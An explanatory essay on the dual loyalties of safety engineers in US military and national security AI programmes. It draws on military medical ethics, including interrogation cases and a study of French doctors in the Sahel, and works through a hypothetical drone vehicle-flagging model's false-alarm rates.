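# Dual loyalty among safety engineers in military and national security AI programs

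## Who the safety engineers are and what pulls them two ways

A safety engineer in a military or national security AI programme finds, measures or limits the ways an AI system can cause unintended harm. Many have another job title. They include test officers, civil servants who review hazard analyses, reliability staff at defence contractors, and researchers at AI companies who monitor models on classified networks. They owe honest judgement to their profession and to the people a faulty system could hurt, but they also owe service to a command, agency or employer that usually wants the system in use soon. The term for this kind of conflict is dual loyalty, which military medicine developed for doctors who answer to both a patient and a commander.

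By February 2026, the US Defense Department had counted 378 separate uses of AI across its branches, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In January 2026, the Defense Secretary had issued an AI strategy that put speed first and set new timelines for development.

### Four kinds of employment

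Uniformed officers do some of the testing. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, pilots fly F-16 fighters that engineers have modified so that AI agents can fly them. The flights began in June 2026 with checks that the aircraft still worked safely after the changes, according to AFMC Command News' *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. A human pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agents, according to DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. By contrast, the main role of officers in the Army's new AI career field is to put AI systems into operation, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). Officers generally cannot quit over a disagreement. Their superiors write the evaluations on which promotion depends, and can remove them from a post or punish disobedience under military law, in serious cases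 by court martial.

Safety engineers who are civil servants check other people's work. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *General Engineers* (2026), a June advertisement for two engineers on the Sentinel nuclear missile, gives a fair picture of their daily work, although Sentinel is not an AI programme. The engineers read the main contractor's hazard analyses, assess the proposed fixes, sit in design reviews and present "risk acceptance recommendations to program leadership". Risk acceptance is the formal decision to field a system despite a known hazard, and it is made by a named official other than the engineer.

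Supervisors can discipline a civil servant, and the agency can dismiss one for misconduct or poor work, though most permanent staff have a right to notice and an appeal. The agency can also abolish the post without finding fault with the person in it. This happened in the Defense Department office that oversees operational test and evaluation, which checks whether military systems perform as required in realistic use. In a May 2025 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions. GAO later found that the cuts had removed staff who assessed individual weapon programmes and had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 systems. Some of the effect had reached the field by the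 following summer. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported GAO's finding that weapons were reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls.

The civil servants who handle AI safety policy are few as well. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office the department picked in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the job of the department's Responsible AI Division was to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring. That job involves both loyalties, which are compatible as long as the tests go well.

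Safety engineers at contractors work beside the people who design the product. Anduril builds autonomous aircraft and command software, and promises its customers new technology "in months, not years". Its job advertisement *Senior System Safety Engineer* (2026) asks for someone to draw up fault trees (diagrams that trace a possible accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it), maintain a database of known hazards, write safety requirements, represent safety at design reviews and lead the corrections after a mishap. Experience with the safety of machine learning software is welcome but not required.

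Pay may add to the pull. Anduril offers $166,000 to $220,000, and most of its full-time offers include shares in the company. The Air Force gives a typical range of $89,508 to $138,370 for the Sentinel posts. A contractor's engineer therefore often has a personal stake in deliveries that the government's engineer lacks. The contractor can also dismiss its engineer, in most American states without giving a reason. A commander cannot dismiss a contractor's engineer, but the government can bar the engineer from a classified contract by withdrawing access, and an unhappy customer can complain to the company.

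Staff of AI companies are the newest group. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment of the company's models on classified systems in which OpenAI keeps control of the safety stack, meaning the trained refusals, filters and monitoring around a model. Its security-cleared engineers work alongside the government. Its security-cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", which doesn't specify whether they can stop a use or only advise on it. The company also runs and updates classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

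Other safety staff test models before anyone relies on them. In its advertisement for a *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, OpenAI says its technical safety and security teams will often design, run and interpret the evaluations it does with government partners. It has also advertised for a *Human Rights & Responsible Deployment Lead (National Security)* to help decide which sensitive uses to approve and how to monitor them. Anthropic also has staff with security clearances on defence and intelligence contracts, and has advertised for a *PERSEC Management Specialist* to add them to those contracts and remove them. Each company hires and fires its own staff, but the government decides whether they may see classified material.

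The official testing rules fit this last group poorly. The Defense Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* gives procedures for testing AI-enabled systems, but as issued in December 2024 it excluded generative AI, the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, until test methods for it matured. A researcher assigned to a classified chatbot therefore had to rely much more on the company's own methods than a contractor's engineer checking an image classifier, who could follow the manual.

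### Command authority, classification and clearance

Command authority is the legal power of a commander or responsible official to decide and to be obeyed. It binds officers directly, civil servants through their supervisors, and company staff through the terms of a contract. Armed forces concentrate decisions this way because someone has to choose while the facts are incomplete and answer for the choice afterwards. The commander may also know things the engineer does not, such as how many soldiers are at risk while they wait for a tool. Being right about a hazard therefore doesn't give an engineer the power to stop the system.

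The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage its release could do. Some material is restricted further, and even people with a Top Secret clearance cannot see it unless an official admits them to that particular compartment or programme. AI companies now work at this level, and OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* is a post for running the security of such work. An engineer on a classified system cannot take a worrying test result to a colleague at a university or describe it at a conference, and telling a journalist may be a crime. The public is also getting less unclassified information. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the department has stopped publishing its weapons test reports.

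A security clearance is the government's permission for a person to see classified information. The engineers can't do the work without one, so it is a condition of employment as well as a safeguard for secrets. The Sentinel engineers must obtain and keep a Top Secret clearance, and Anduril's must be eligible for a Secret clearance. One permission is seldom enough. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* lists duties that include tracking each employee's eligibility, separate accesses, briefings and customer approvals, and guiding staff through the events they have to report. If the government withdraws any of these permissions, the engineer may have to leave the project without being dismissed and without any finding about the quality of their work. Clearance also gives the government its only leverage over all four groups, and a person who loses it will struggle to find similar work elsewhere.

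### A model that flags vehicles

In a hypothetical case that shows where these pressures meet, a model scans drone video and flags vehicles it classifies as military for an analyst to review. A real counterpart is Maven, a Defense Department project that has used AI since 2017 to detect and identify objects in imagery and video. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military and 9,900 civilian. The model correctly flags 95 of the military vehicles and misses five. It also wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles, which is 198. The analyst therefore receives 293 flags, and about 68% of them are for civilian vehicles, although the model wrongly flags only one civilian vehicle in 50. This happens because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to one, so even a 2% error rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

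Nobody has tested the model in winter. Snow covers markings and changes the contrast between vehicles and the ground, so the model will probably make more mistakes. Suppose its error rate on civilian vehicles rises to 5% and it still detects 95% of military ones.

| Conditions | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Civilian share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, 2% error on civilian vehicles | 95 | 198 | about 68% |
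| Winter, if that error is 5% | 95 | 495 | about 84% |

If p is the share of vehicles that are military, d the share of military vehicles the model flags, and e the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags, then the civilian share of all flags is e(1 − p) / [e(1 − p) + dp]. The result depends heavily on p, which is a property of the place, not the software. Where one vehicle in ten is military, only about 16% of the flags from the same model, with the same 2% error rate, are civilian. A test report from one region can therefore mislead a commander in another, even if every figure in it is correct.

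The command wants the system in three weeks, but the winter tests would take three months. The command may have good reason to hurry, because until the model arrives analysts have to search the video by eye, and they will miss vehicles too. The engineer still cannot honestly give a winter error rate, because the 5% is an assumption and the true figure could be 2% or 10%.

### Three questions an engineer may raise

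To check whether the system works as specified, testers measure its performance against a written requirement. The model passes if the requirement is to find 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flag no more than 2% of civilian ones in clear weather, but nobody yet knows whether it would pass if the requirement covered all seasons. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Defense Department, had this sort of test in mind when its 2019 *AI Principles* proposed that military AI should be "reliable", meaning that testers have checked it within "an explicit, well-defined domain of use". Under the department's manual, testers keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see. They include examples unlike the training data, such as winter footage in this case, to find out how a model performs when conditions change.

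A safety engineer has to ask whom the system might harm by mistake. A model can meet its specification and still be dangerous, since the people who wrote the specification may have asked for the wrong thing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures of a model's performance may not track its performance in operations (CNAS, 2025). To find the harm, the engineer has to learn what happens to the 198 wrong flags after they leave the software. An analyst with an hour for each flag will probably discard most of the errors, while one with 20 seconds may pass many of them on. Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, gave Worldcrunch a similar case. A system tags a truck as military because its colour and size match. A person checking that explanation might see that nobody had looked at the licence plate or the maker's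 logo, which would show that the truck is a commercial model.

Performance and accidental harm are both matters for experts, because evidence can settle much of what is in dispute, and getting that evidence takes training and access. Untrained readers can easily misread the results. The model classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, and few buyers would guess that two flags in three are wrong. A model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. An engineer can establish that 68% of flagged vehicles are civilian and estimate what analysts will do with them. But measurement can't settle how much of this risk is tolerable, given what soldiers lose by waiting, and the department has formal risk levels and named officials for deciding that.

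The engineer has no special standing on whether anyone should build the system at all. That depends on whether a war is just, what a state may watch from the air, and how far people should hand the search for targets to machines. Someone who can calculate a false alarm rate knows no more about these questions than a nurse or a bus driver, and all three pay for the system and may vote on the government that orders it. The Defense Innovation Board's five principles cover how to build and use AI, but not whether to build a given system.

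Engineers still ask the question, often because of their own work. David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy, told Worldcrunch that the intelligence community was probably using an algorithm he had helped develop to study the structure of the brain, which he had never intended. "And so then what are my obligations as a researcher?" he asked. A citizen with no part in the work can have an opinion about such a use, but doesn't have to decide whether to keep contributing to it. If the programme is classified, the engineer may also be one of very few citizens who know there is anything to object to.

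## How military medicine defines and handles dual loyalty

The usual definition of dual loyalty grew out of South Africa's reckoning with apartheid. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that health professionals had been complicit in torture or silent about it, and that some had taken an active part in racist health services. In November 2000, Physicians for Human Rights, an American organisation, and the University of Cape Town brought clinicians, ethicists and lawyers together in Durban to work on guidance. The resulting report, *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice* (International Dual Loyalty Working Group, 2002), describes dual loyalty as owing duties to a patient and, at the same time, to somebody else, often the state, whether or not anyone has spelled those duties out.

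The group also gave a narrower wording, in which dual loyalty is a conflict between a clinician's duties to a patient and obligations, "real or perceived", to someone else, such as an employer or an insurer. Under the first wording, a military doctor always has dual loyalty, even while setting a broken wrist that the patient and the army both want healed. The narrower wording applies only when the patient and the army want different things. The first is more useful because it distinguishes having two loyalties from the conflicts this sometimes produces, and much of the argument in military medicine is about how often those conflicts occur.

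Demands on a military doctor can be express or implied. In an example from Physicians for Human Rights, a commander might order a doctor to clear patients for battle, or might only keep reminding the doctors that the enemy has more troops. Implied pressure can be harder to resist because there is no order to refuse or report.

The working group worried most about cases in which serving the state would violate a patient's human rights. For those cases, the Carnegie Council's *Conflicting Interests* (2001) proposed a starting rule that no health professional should put the state's wishes above the patient's interests. Many conflicts of loyalty in the military are milder. A commander may ask for more of a soldier's medical history than the doctor thinks necessary, which breaches a confidence but is far less serious than torture. Leonard Rubenstein, who directed the project, explained the group's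 position on such cases at a 2008 workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Military Medical Ethics*. He said that a competent standard-setting authority should establish any exceptions to loyalty to the patient, which would keep commanders and individual doctors from making them up on the spot.

Later writers have kept the idea largely unchanged. *A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings* (2025) uses a very similar definition and lists combat zones and military detention among the places where the conflicts are most pronounced. According to *Military Healthcare Ethics*, a review of work published up to June 2025, dual loyalty is still central to the ethical tensions that military clinicians face.

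### Conflict of interest, disagreement and disloyalty

A conflict of interest arises when a private interest, such as money, could bias someone's professional judgement. Dual loyalty can arise without one. A contractor's engineer who owns shares in the company has a conflict of interest when she assesses its product. A civil servant with no shares may still have dual loyalty, with a duty to give the command a quick answer and a duty to give the public a careful one. The contractor can address the conflict of interest by giving the assessment to someone without shares. Reassignment doesn't resolve dual loyalty when a military doctor hands a patient to another military doctor, because the second doctor has the same two obligations. The two problems often occur together, when superiors who want a certain answer also control promotion.

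Openness helps with both. Vinson's *Dual Loyalty and the Medical Profession for Australian Defence Force Medical Officers* quotes the Royal Australasian College of Physicians' warning that trouble is most likely when one party doesn't know about the doctor's other responsibilities. Edmund Howe, a psychiatrist who teaches ethics at the US military's medical school, told the 2008 workshop that before asking a soldier about drug use, for example, the doctor should say what happens if the soldier reports any.

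Plain disagreement differs from a conflict of loyalties. Two competent doctors can read the same scan differently while wanting the same thing for the patient. If a commander thinks the vehicle-flagging model wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles in winter and the engineer thinks 10%, they disagree about a fact that tests would settle. It becomes a conflict of loyalties if the commander asks the engineer to write 2% anyway, or to leave winter out of the report.

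In military medicine, "dual loyalty" refers to a doctor's obligations to patients and to the military. Both obligations are lawful, and the state asked for both when it hired a doctor as an officer. The term implies no wrongdoing, unlike in politics, where people use it to accuse a citizen of secretly favouring a foreign country.

An older name for dual loyalty is mixed agency, which means acting on behalf of more than one party. In *Physician-Soldier*, a chapter in a 2003 US Army textbook, Sidel and Levy use the term for any situation in which a physician has obligations to others as well as to the patient. Their civilian examples include a doctor who must report syphilis to the health authorities or a gunshot wound to the police. The Institute of Medicine treated mixed agency and dual loyalty as synonyms. Sidel and Levy point out that civilian doctors can usually escape a serious conflict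 by referring the patient elsewhere or resigning, but military doctors serve fixed terms in assigned posts.

### Four positions on what a doctor should do

One case at the 2008 workshop concerned a soldier with a head injury from a roadside bomb. After six weeks of treatment he is stable, but he still has daily headaches and sleeps badly, and a second blast would probably do him more harm than the first. He asks for other duties. The doctor suspects he is exaggerating, although he clearly has lasting symptoms. His unit badly needs experienced soldiers, replacements are months away, and the chain of command is pressing the doctor to sign him fit for patrol.

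The World Medical Association, an international body of doctors' organisations, puts the duties of a physician first. Its code, as the International Dual Loyalty Working Group quoted it in 2002, said that a doctor owes patients "complete loyalty". On this view, the doctor should state the risk honestly and recommend what is best for the soldier. The commander may still send him on patrol, but must do so without a false medical certificate. Holders of this view accept that the army has a claim on the doctor, but not an equal one. Scott Allen, a specialist in prison health, told the workshop that recognising competing loyalties "is not the same as equating them". Another participant defended the position as a division of labour in which the physician should represent the patient, because the commander makes the final decision and may have to put the mission first. But the rest of the patrol,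 who would go out a man short if the soldier stayed behind, may be the doctor's patients too.

Howe prefers to weigh the two roles against each other. In *A Proposed Ethic for Military Medicine*, Beam and Howe start from the presumption that a military doctor is a doctor first, then set out when the army may override a soldier's wishes about his own treatment. The army's needs prevail in cases of military necessity, which they say exists whenever the completion of the mission could be significantly affected. In other cases, the soldier decides unless the treatment would directly help the mission, and saving money does not count as direct help. If the treatment would directly help, the army may impose it when the risk to the soldier is low but not when it is high.

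Once somebody declares a military necessity, the procedure never reaches the question of risk. Beam and Howe note that US law gives the power to make this declaration to the Secretary of the Army or a delegate, advised by medical and tactical leaders, rather than to the doctor.

People who apply the procedure in good faith can also reach opposite conclusions. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Defense Department obtained a waiver that let it give troops pyridostigmine bromide, a drug for a muscle disease, without their informed consent. The drug was meant as a pretreatment against nerve agents, a use that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved. Sidel and Levy thought that the evidence that the drug would work was inadequate and that the circumstances were not extraordinary enough to dispense with consent. In a reply printed after their chapter, Howe pointed out that Saddam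 Hussein had already used chemical weapons against the Kurds and that the drug's only purpose was to protect the soldiers who took it. They disagreed about how great the danger was and how well the drug worked, and no rule about loyalty could have settled those questions.

Howe generally defends letting line officers decide what is militarily necessary on the grounds that they know far more about the mission than doctors do. That is a good reason to let them judge what the mission needs, but it gives them no special insight into how much a patient should bear for it.

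In *Dual Loyalty of Physicians in the Military and in Civilian Life*, Benatar and Upshur (2008) use public health ethics to judge when a third party's claim on a doctor is legitimate. In a passage that Vinson quotes, they say that giving priority to the individual is necessary but "not always a sufficient ethical guide" when the common good is under serious threat. NATO's standard on military healthcare ethics, published in June 2025, similarly offers clinicians a framework for considering a decision from the patient's, the clinical, the legal and the military or societal perspective.

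Competing loyalties are harder to weigh in an operating theatre. Vinson retells a case from Howe in which a superior ordered an American military surgeon to withhold treatment from a wounded enemy soldier so that he could treat an American who would arrive later. The surgeon disobeyed and operated on the enemy soldier. He never said what happened to the American, "and no one asked".

Sidel and Levy reject the whole attempt to combine the roles. They call the physician-soldier "an inherent moral impossibility", because medicine puts the patient's welfare first and an army puts the effectiveness of its fighting force and obedience to command first. They group the resulting dilemmas under five headings:

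- subordinating the patient's best interests
- overriding the patient's wishes
- failing to provide care
- blurring the line between combatants and non-combatants
- preventing doctors from acting as moral agents

Sidel and Levy use the shortage of penicillin in North Africa during the Second World War as an example of military needs taking priority over patients' medical needs. Doctors often gave the drug to men with venereal disease rather than men with infected wounds, because those with venereal disease could return to duty sooner. Sidel and Levy also argue that military doctors come to see soldiers as "us" and the enemy as "them", regardless of what the Geneva Conventions require of medical staff. They accept that soldiers need and deserve medical care, but want doctors outside military control to provide it.

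The textbook's editors invited Sidel and Levy's chapter as the strongest case against their own view. William Madden and Brian Carter, whom Vinson quotes, argue that the ends of medicine and the military are different but "compatible, even mutually supportive". Both benefit from a healthy army. The harder question for Sidel and Levy is how much their remedy would change. A civilian doctor in North Africa would have had no more penicillin than a military one, but might have had more freedom to give it to the wounded.

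Other writers think that armed forces can prevent most conflicts by settling them in advance. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, assumes that medical resources will stay scarce throughout a large war and concludes that commanders should endorse clear ethical guidance before the fighting starts, so that clinicians don't have to work out each dilemma alone. Speakers at the Institute of Medicine workshop gave civilian examples of how an organisation can protect medical judgement. In large companies, occupational physicians usually report to another physician, which partly shields them from business priorities. In American college sport, the head team physician decides whether an injured student plays, and the coach cannot overrule the physician. A study of prison medicine that Vinson cites recommends separating the staff who treat patients from those who carry out medical tasks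 for the state. An army that did the same would have one doctor treat the soldier with the head injury and another certify his fitness, though a small unit in the field may have only one doctor.

Beam and Howe also think significant conflicts are "very rare" because good care for soldiers normally serves the army as well. Policy can make these conflicts rarer, but whether it does so in the patient's favour depends on who writes it.

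### What the Defense Health Board recommended in 2015

In January 2013 the Defense Department asked the Defense Health Board, an independent committee that advises it on health, how military clinicians should balance their obligations to patients against their obligations, as officers, to help commanders keep forces ready. It also asked how much freedom clinicians should have to refuse medical procedures, or to ask to be excused from military operations, on ethical grounds. The board's *Ethical Guidelines and Practices for U.S. Military Medical Professionals* answered both questions in March 2015.

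The Board recommended that the department ensure, throughout its policies, that "the military health care professional's first ethical obligation is to the patient". It had reviewed the codes of several health professions and found them consistent with each other and applicable to much of military practice. It therefore saw little need for separate ethical standards for military doctors, though it wanted the department to write an overarching code based on the civilian ones.

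The Board treated refusing a medical procedure differently from refusing to take part in an operation. It said commanders should excuse clinicians from procedures that violate their professional code, the standards of their state medical board, or the core tenets of their religious or moral beliefs, but should not let anyone use this to avoid hardship duty, in order to protect morale and discipline. Commanders should not excuse clinicians from an operation about which they have ethical reservations if their primary role is to care for the troops taking part. A surgeon could therefore refuse a procedure that her code forbids, but could not refuse to deploy on the grounds that the campaign was unwise, since the soldiers would be wounded with or without her. If an operation is illegal, however, the Board held that every member of the armed forces, whatever their specialty, must do everything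 possible to stop it or refuse to take part.

The Board also said who should resolve disputes. If a procedure conflicts only with the clinician's own beliefs, the senior medical officer should look for a similarly qualified replacement. If it is unethical under any applicable code or other system, the people involved should try to resolve the matter before going ahead, as far as time allows. If they can't, the commander should hear the opposing views and "must make the final decision regarding military operational readiness".

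This last rule is in tension with a first obligation to the patient. The most natural way to reconcile them is to let the commander decide what the unit will do, while the clinician keeps the right to refuse to perform the offending procedure personally. For the soldier with the head injury, the doctor could refuse to certify him fit and the commander could still send him on patrol. Colonel Elspeth Ritchie, an army psychiatrist, described a similar existing practice to the 2008 workshop, in which the commander has the final say on return to duty but usually relies on the physician's recommendation.

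### What the Defense Department adopted

The Department of Defense responded formally in Instruction 6025.27, *Medical Ethics in the Military Health System* (2017). It accepted much of what the Board had said about training and advice, but weakened or dropped several protections for clinicians. The instruction's May 2025 amendment was administrative and updated the language to comply with an executive order.

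| Matter | Defense Health Board, 2015 | Instruction 6025.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to the patient | The "first ethical obligation" | "A primary responsibility", with allowance for extraordinary circumstances of mission or military necessity |
| Procedures that breach a professional code | Commanders should excuse the clinician | The services must tell clinicians how to request recusal; no duty to grant it |
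| Whole operations | No excusal for clinicians whose primary role is to care for the troops taking part | No specific rule |
| Confidentiality | Privileges similar to those of chaplains and military lawyers | Privacy within the limits of the law; training on the exceptions |
| Advice on dilemmas | Ethics consultants, with remote help for deployed staff | Adopted, with an online portal |

The change from "first" to "a primary" responsibility is significant because a person can have several primary responsibilities. The instruction acknowledges that the professions' codes put patients "first and foremost", but directs clinicians to seek ethical consultation when the mission creates an exception. It does not specify whose interests should prevail after the consultation.

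The Board's advice on refusal changed more. The Board had advised letting clinicians decline to perform an act, but the instruction relies on a 2013 law about individual "expressions of belief". The armed forces will accommodate these expressions, including those of beliefs grounded in a professional code, unless doing so could harm military readiness, unit cohesion, or good order and discipline. A commander who badly wants a procedure done will usually think that readiness depends on it, so the protection is weakest when the clinician is most likely to need it. The instruction also preserves the department's power to discipline people for conduct that military law forbids.

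Confidentiality matters because soldiers who expect a doctor to inform their commander may hide their symptoms or see a civilian doctor. The Board had heard that commanders sometimes asked for more medical detail than they needed. Nobody can order a chaplain to break a soldier's confidence, but the department did not extend the chaplains' privileges to clinicians. It told the services to teach commanders the legal and ethical limits on what clinicians may tell them.

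The instruction did add some support for clinicians under pressure. It requires the services to support health staff in advising their commanders directly on medical ethics, and deployed clinicians can take a dilemma to trained consultants outside their own facility. A consultant can tell a junior doctor that an objection is sound but cannot make the commander accept it.

### Clinicians in interrogations after 2001

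The most serious test of these ideas, the interrogation of terrorism suspects, came before either document existed. *Advancing Medical Professionalism in US Military Detainee Treatment* (Rubenstein, Allen and Guze, 2016) summarises the evidence on how clinicians took part. According to a Senate committee's summary, released in late 2014, health professionals working for the CIA supervised waterboarding and approved of shackling naked detainees in a standing position for as long as a week to keep them awake. An independent task force of 20 experts in bioethics, military medicine and human rights found that the Defense Department and the CIA had "required" clinicians to act against their professional obligations, and that rogue individuals were not to blame.

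Rubenstein led Physicians for Human Rights for years, and he and Allen had long campaigned on the subject, so they are not neutral. But much of their argument relies on the Senate summary and the agencies' own written guidance.

They say the Defense Department and the CIA redefined medical ethics and never claimed that military necessity justified setting it aside. The Defense Department told physicians and psychologists that the duties to do good and avoid harm did not bind them in assignments outside patient care, such as interrogation. Its guidelines had them assess a detainee's psychological strengths and vulnerabilities and help interrogators use the results. The CIA reduced "do no harm" to preventing severe pain or suffering. Both agencies came to treat obeying the law as all that professional ethics required.

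The working group's definition has a gap because it refers only to obligations to a patient. An agency that declares a detainee not to be a patient can therefore say that the doctor has only one loyalty. James Childress, who chaired the planning of the 2008 workshop, asked participants whether a clinician's duties as a provider come from the relationship with the person or from the use of medical knowledge and skill. Most professional bodies had effectively chosen the second answer by holding that physicians have no legitimate part in an individual interrogation, whatever their assignment, even when the methods are lawful.

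Wiggins (2026), in a paper for an ethics symposium at the US Army's staff college, found the same mechanism in the far worse case of Nazi doctors, who followed new rules and roles the state had created for them. He argued that the military clinicians he teaches will face similar pressures, and that their susceptibility differs from that of the Nazi doctors "not so much in kind as in degree". That comparison is open to dispute, but he is right that a doctor whose official role has changed may feel no conflict. The number of dilemmas clinicians report is therefore a poor measure of how well an army protects its patients.

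Force-feeding at Guantanamo Bay raised a different problem, because both sides appealed to the detainee's interests. Department officials told the 2008 workshop that their policy preserved life, and that a confined man might be starving himself out of despair or because other prisoners pressed him to. The World Medical Association and the American Medical Association hold that doctors must not force-feed a mentally competent hunger striker. The principle of putting the patient first does not alone settle whether his life or his choice should prevail. The department left the decision to the task force commander, on a physician's recommendation. A Navy nurse who refused to take part spent almost a year under threat of prosecution and discharge.

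The Defense Health Board did not call for an end to clinicians' involvement in interrogation or force-feeding, which Rubenstein and colleagues considered a serious deficiency. The ethical principles in Instruction 6025.27 forbid clinicians from taking part in torture or cruel treatment and require them to report suspected cases, but do not mention interrogation or force-feeding.

### The Hoffman report

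Defenders of the physician-first view rely on professional associations to uphold ethical limits when a government loosens them. The American Psychological Association failed to do so. It was the only health professional organisation to take a permissive view of its members' role in interrogations, which it set out in a 2005 task force report. In 2015 it published the Hoffman report, an independent investigation by the law firm Sidley Austin. According to Rubenstein and colleagues' summary, the investigation found that the association had colluded with the Defense Department in approving psychologists' participation and had helped to mask the resulting abuses.

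The association then reversed its position and barred psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. By 2016 no professional organisation defended such work. But the ten years in between show a weakness in the working group's proposal that a standard-setting authority decide the exceptions to loyalty. Such an authority has to be independent of the third party. The association was not, and a military psychologist who consulted its guidance in good faith during those years had little means of knowing this. The other associations had condemned the practice but could not stop it, because the department declined to change its directives.

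### French doctors in the Sahel

Interrogation is an extreme case and an unusual assignment. *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel* (Lamblin, Derkenne et al., 2021) gives one of the more detailed accounts of ordinary deployments. Between May 2019 and January 2020, Antoine Lamblin interviewed 20 French military doctors who had served in Mali or Chad since 2016. Ten were general practitioners with combat units, and ten were specialists in surgical teams (six anaesthetists, two orthopaedic surgeons and two abdominal surgeons). The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average and used a guide with open questions. Two researchers independently coded five of the transcripts to agree on a set of categories, which they then applied to the rest.

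All 20 doctors said they had faced several ethical dilemmas, all involving civilians or "persons under control" (the French term for detainees) rather than French soldiers. This helps reconcile the study with Beam and Howe's claim that serious conflicts are very rare, since they were mainly writing about doctors who treat their own army's soldiers. Those patients and the army usually want the same thing, whereas their interests are much more likely to differ when the patient is a villager or a captured fighter. Conflicts can still arise when doctors treat their own side. Doctors in other armies have reported commanders pressing them over whether sick or injured soldiers could return to their posts, though none of the French doctors described this.

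Thirteen of the 20 had treated people mainly to serve a military purpose, such as gathering information or pleasing a village leader. One general practitioner's superiors wanted him to see 70 patients in two hours, and he objected that handing out pills at that speed was politics and needed no doctor. Another was ordered to stop treating civilians in retaliation for a strike by local staff, but he and his colleagues did not obey. A specialist withheld a blood transfusion from a wounded enemy fighter to save supplies for French troops. The man later lost a leg, and the doctor still wondered whether more treatment would have saved it.

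Some of the doctors' answers fit Sidel and Levy's argument. Three of the 20 doctors raised the question of whom they would operate on first if a French soldier and an enemy arrived together, though none of the three had faced that choice. All three said they would treat the French soldier first, and one said he would do so even if the Frenchman's injuries were less severe, while admitting that the rules forbid it. All 20 felt comfortable being both caregiver and soldier, but this is weak evidence against Sidel and Levy, because they predicted that doctors in uniform would identify with their unit.

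Some of the dilemmas had causes other than dual loyalty. One doctor diagnosed advanced lymphoma in a five-year-old and knew that nobody in the country could treat it, a problem in which commanders played no part. Lamblin and colleagues attribute many of the cases to scarce resources, security constraints or hostility towards the enemy, and note that doctors on civilian humanitarian missions report similar dilemmas. Moving doctors out of the army would not resolve most of those difficulties.

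The doctors described their own past conduct to a colleague from a French military hospital. Anonymity probably made them franker, but they may have forgotten or left out their worst decisions. The sample was also only twenty volunteers, so it cannot show how common any of these dilemmas was across the force.

The study is more informative about what good policy might do. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American and British forces had rules on which local people their hospitals could admit. Civilians and soldiers from outside the coalition got a bed only if coalition troops did not need it, or if coalition operations had injured them. Such a rule settles an agonising choice for doctors in advance, largely in favour of coalition troops. France had no equivalent and told its doctors to treat everyone according to medical need, so its doctors in the Sahel had to deal with shortages themselves. Many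 turned to more senior military doctors. Eleven said this medical chain of command helped them reach decisions, but seven said it had at times failed to support them and simply passed on orders from headquarters.

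## Whether the medical idea fits engineers

Military doctors have a special position because of particular features of their work, and engineers have a claim to a similar position only if their work shares those features. The argument for extending the medical idea to them runs as follows:

1. The professional has a special duty to identifiable people.
2. Those people depend on expert judgement that they cannot check.
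3. The command has reasons to override that judgement.
4. Therefore, the professional needs a protected duty to put those people first.

A special duty arises from a relationship. Everyone has a duty not to injure strangers, but only a doctor who has taken on a patient has a duty to treat that patient's headaches. A duty is protected if superiors may not punish the professional for carrying it out. The soldier with the head injury fits the argument well because he is a single, identifiable patient who cannot read his own scan, and his unit wants him back on patrol.

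### Who would take the patient's place

An engineer has no patient. Nobody comes to a test officer with a complaint, confides in them and agrees to an examination.

The soldiers who will use the system are the closest match to a patient. The engineer often knows which unit will receive it, and soldiers usually can't refuse to use what the army issues. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, considered such a case in *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*. An engineer at a private firm specifies safety interlocks, which block a machine from acting until conditions are safe, so that troops don't set off live munitions while loading them. The board found that protecting those troops is entirely consistent with an engineer's duties. But soldiers also suffer when useful equipment arrives late, so the engineer can't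 decide whether to delay it from loyalty to them alone. Unlike patients, the soldiers don't choose between these two risks themselves, because a commander chooses for them.

Civilians near the targets may have the most to lose, but they have no relationship with the engineer. Fichtelberg (2006), a criminal justice scholar, offers a different basis for a duty to them in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*. He argues that engineers have a "second order responsibility" for the weapons they help to make, similar to the criminal liability of an accessory. In his view, they are responsible for which company they work for, whom it sells to and what kind of weapon they develop. He doesn't blame an engineer who designs an ordinary weapon that an army then uses against civilians. On this view, civilians have a claim on the engineer because the engineer contributes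 to the harm, but they have the same claim on the programmer and the sales director, so the safety engineer has no special duty to them.

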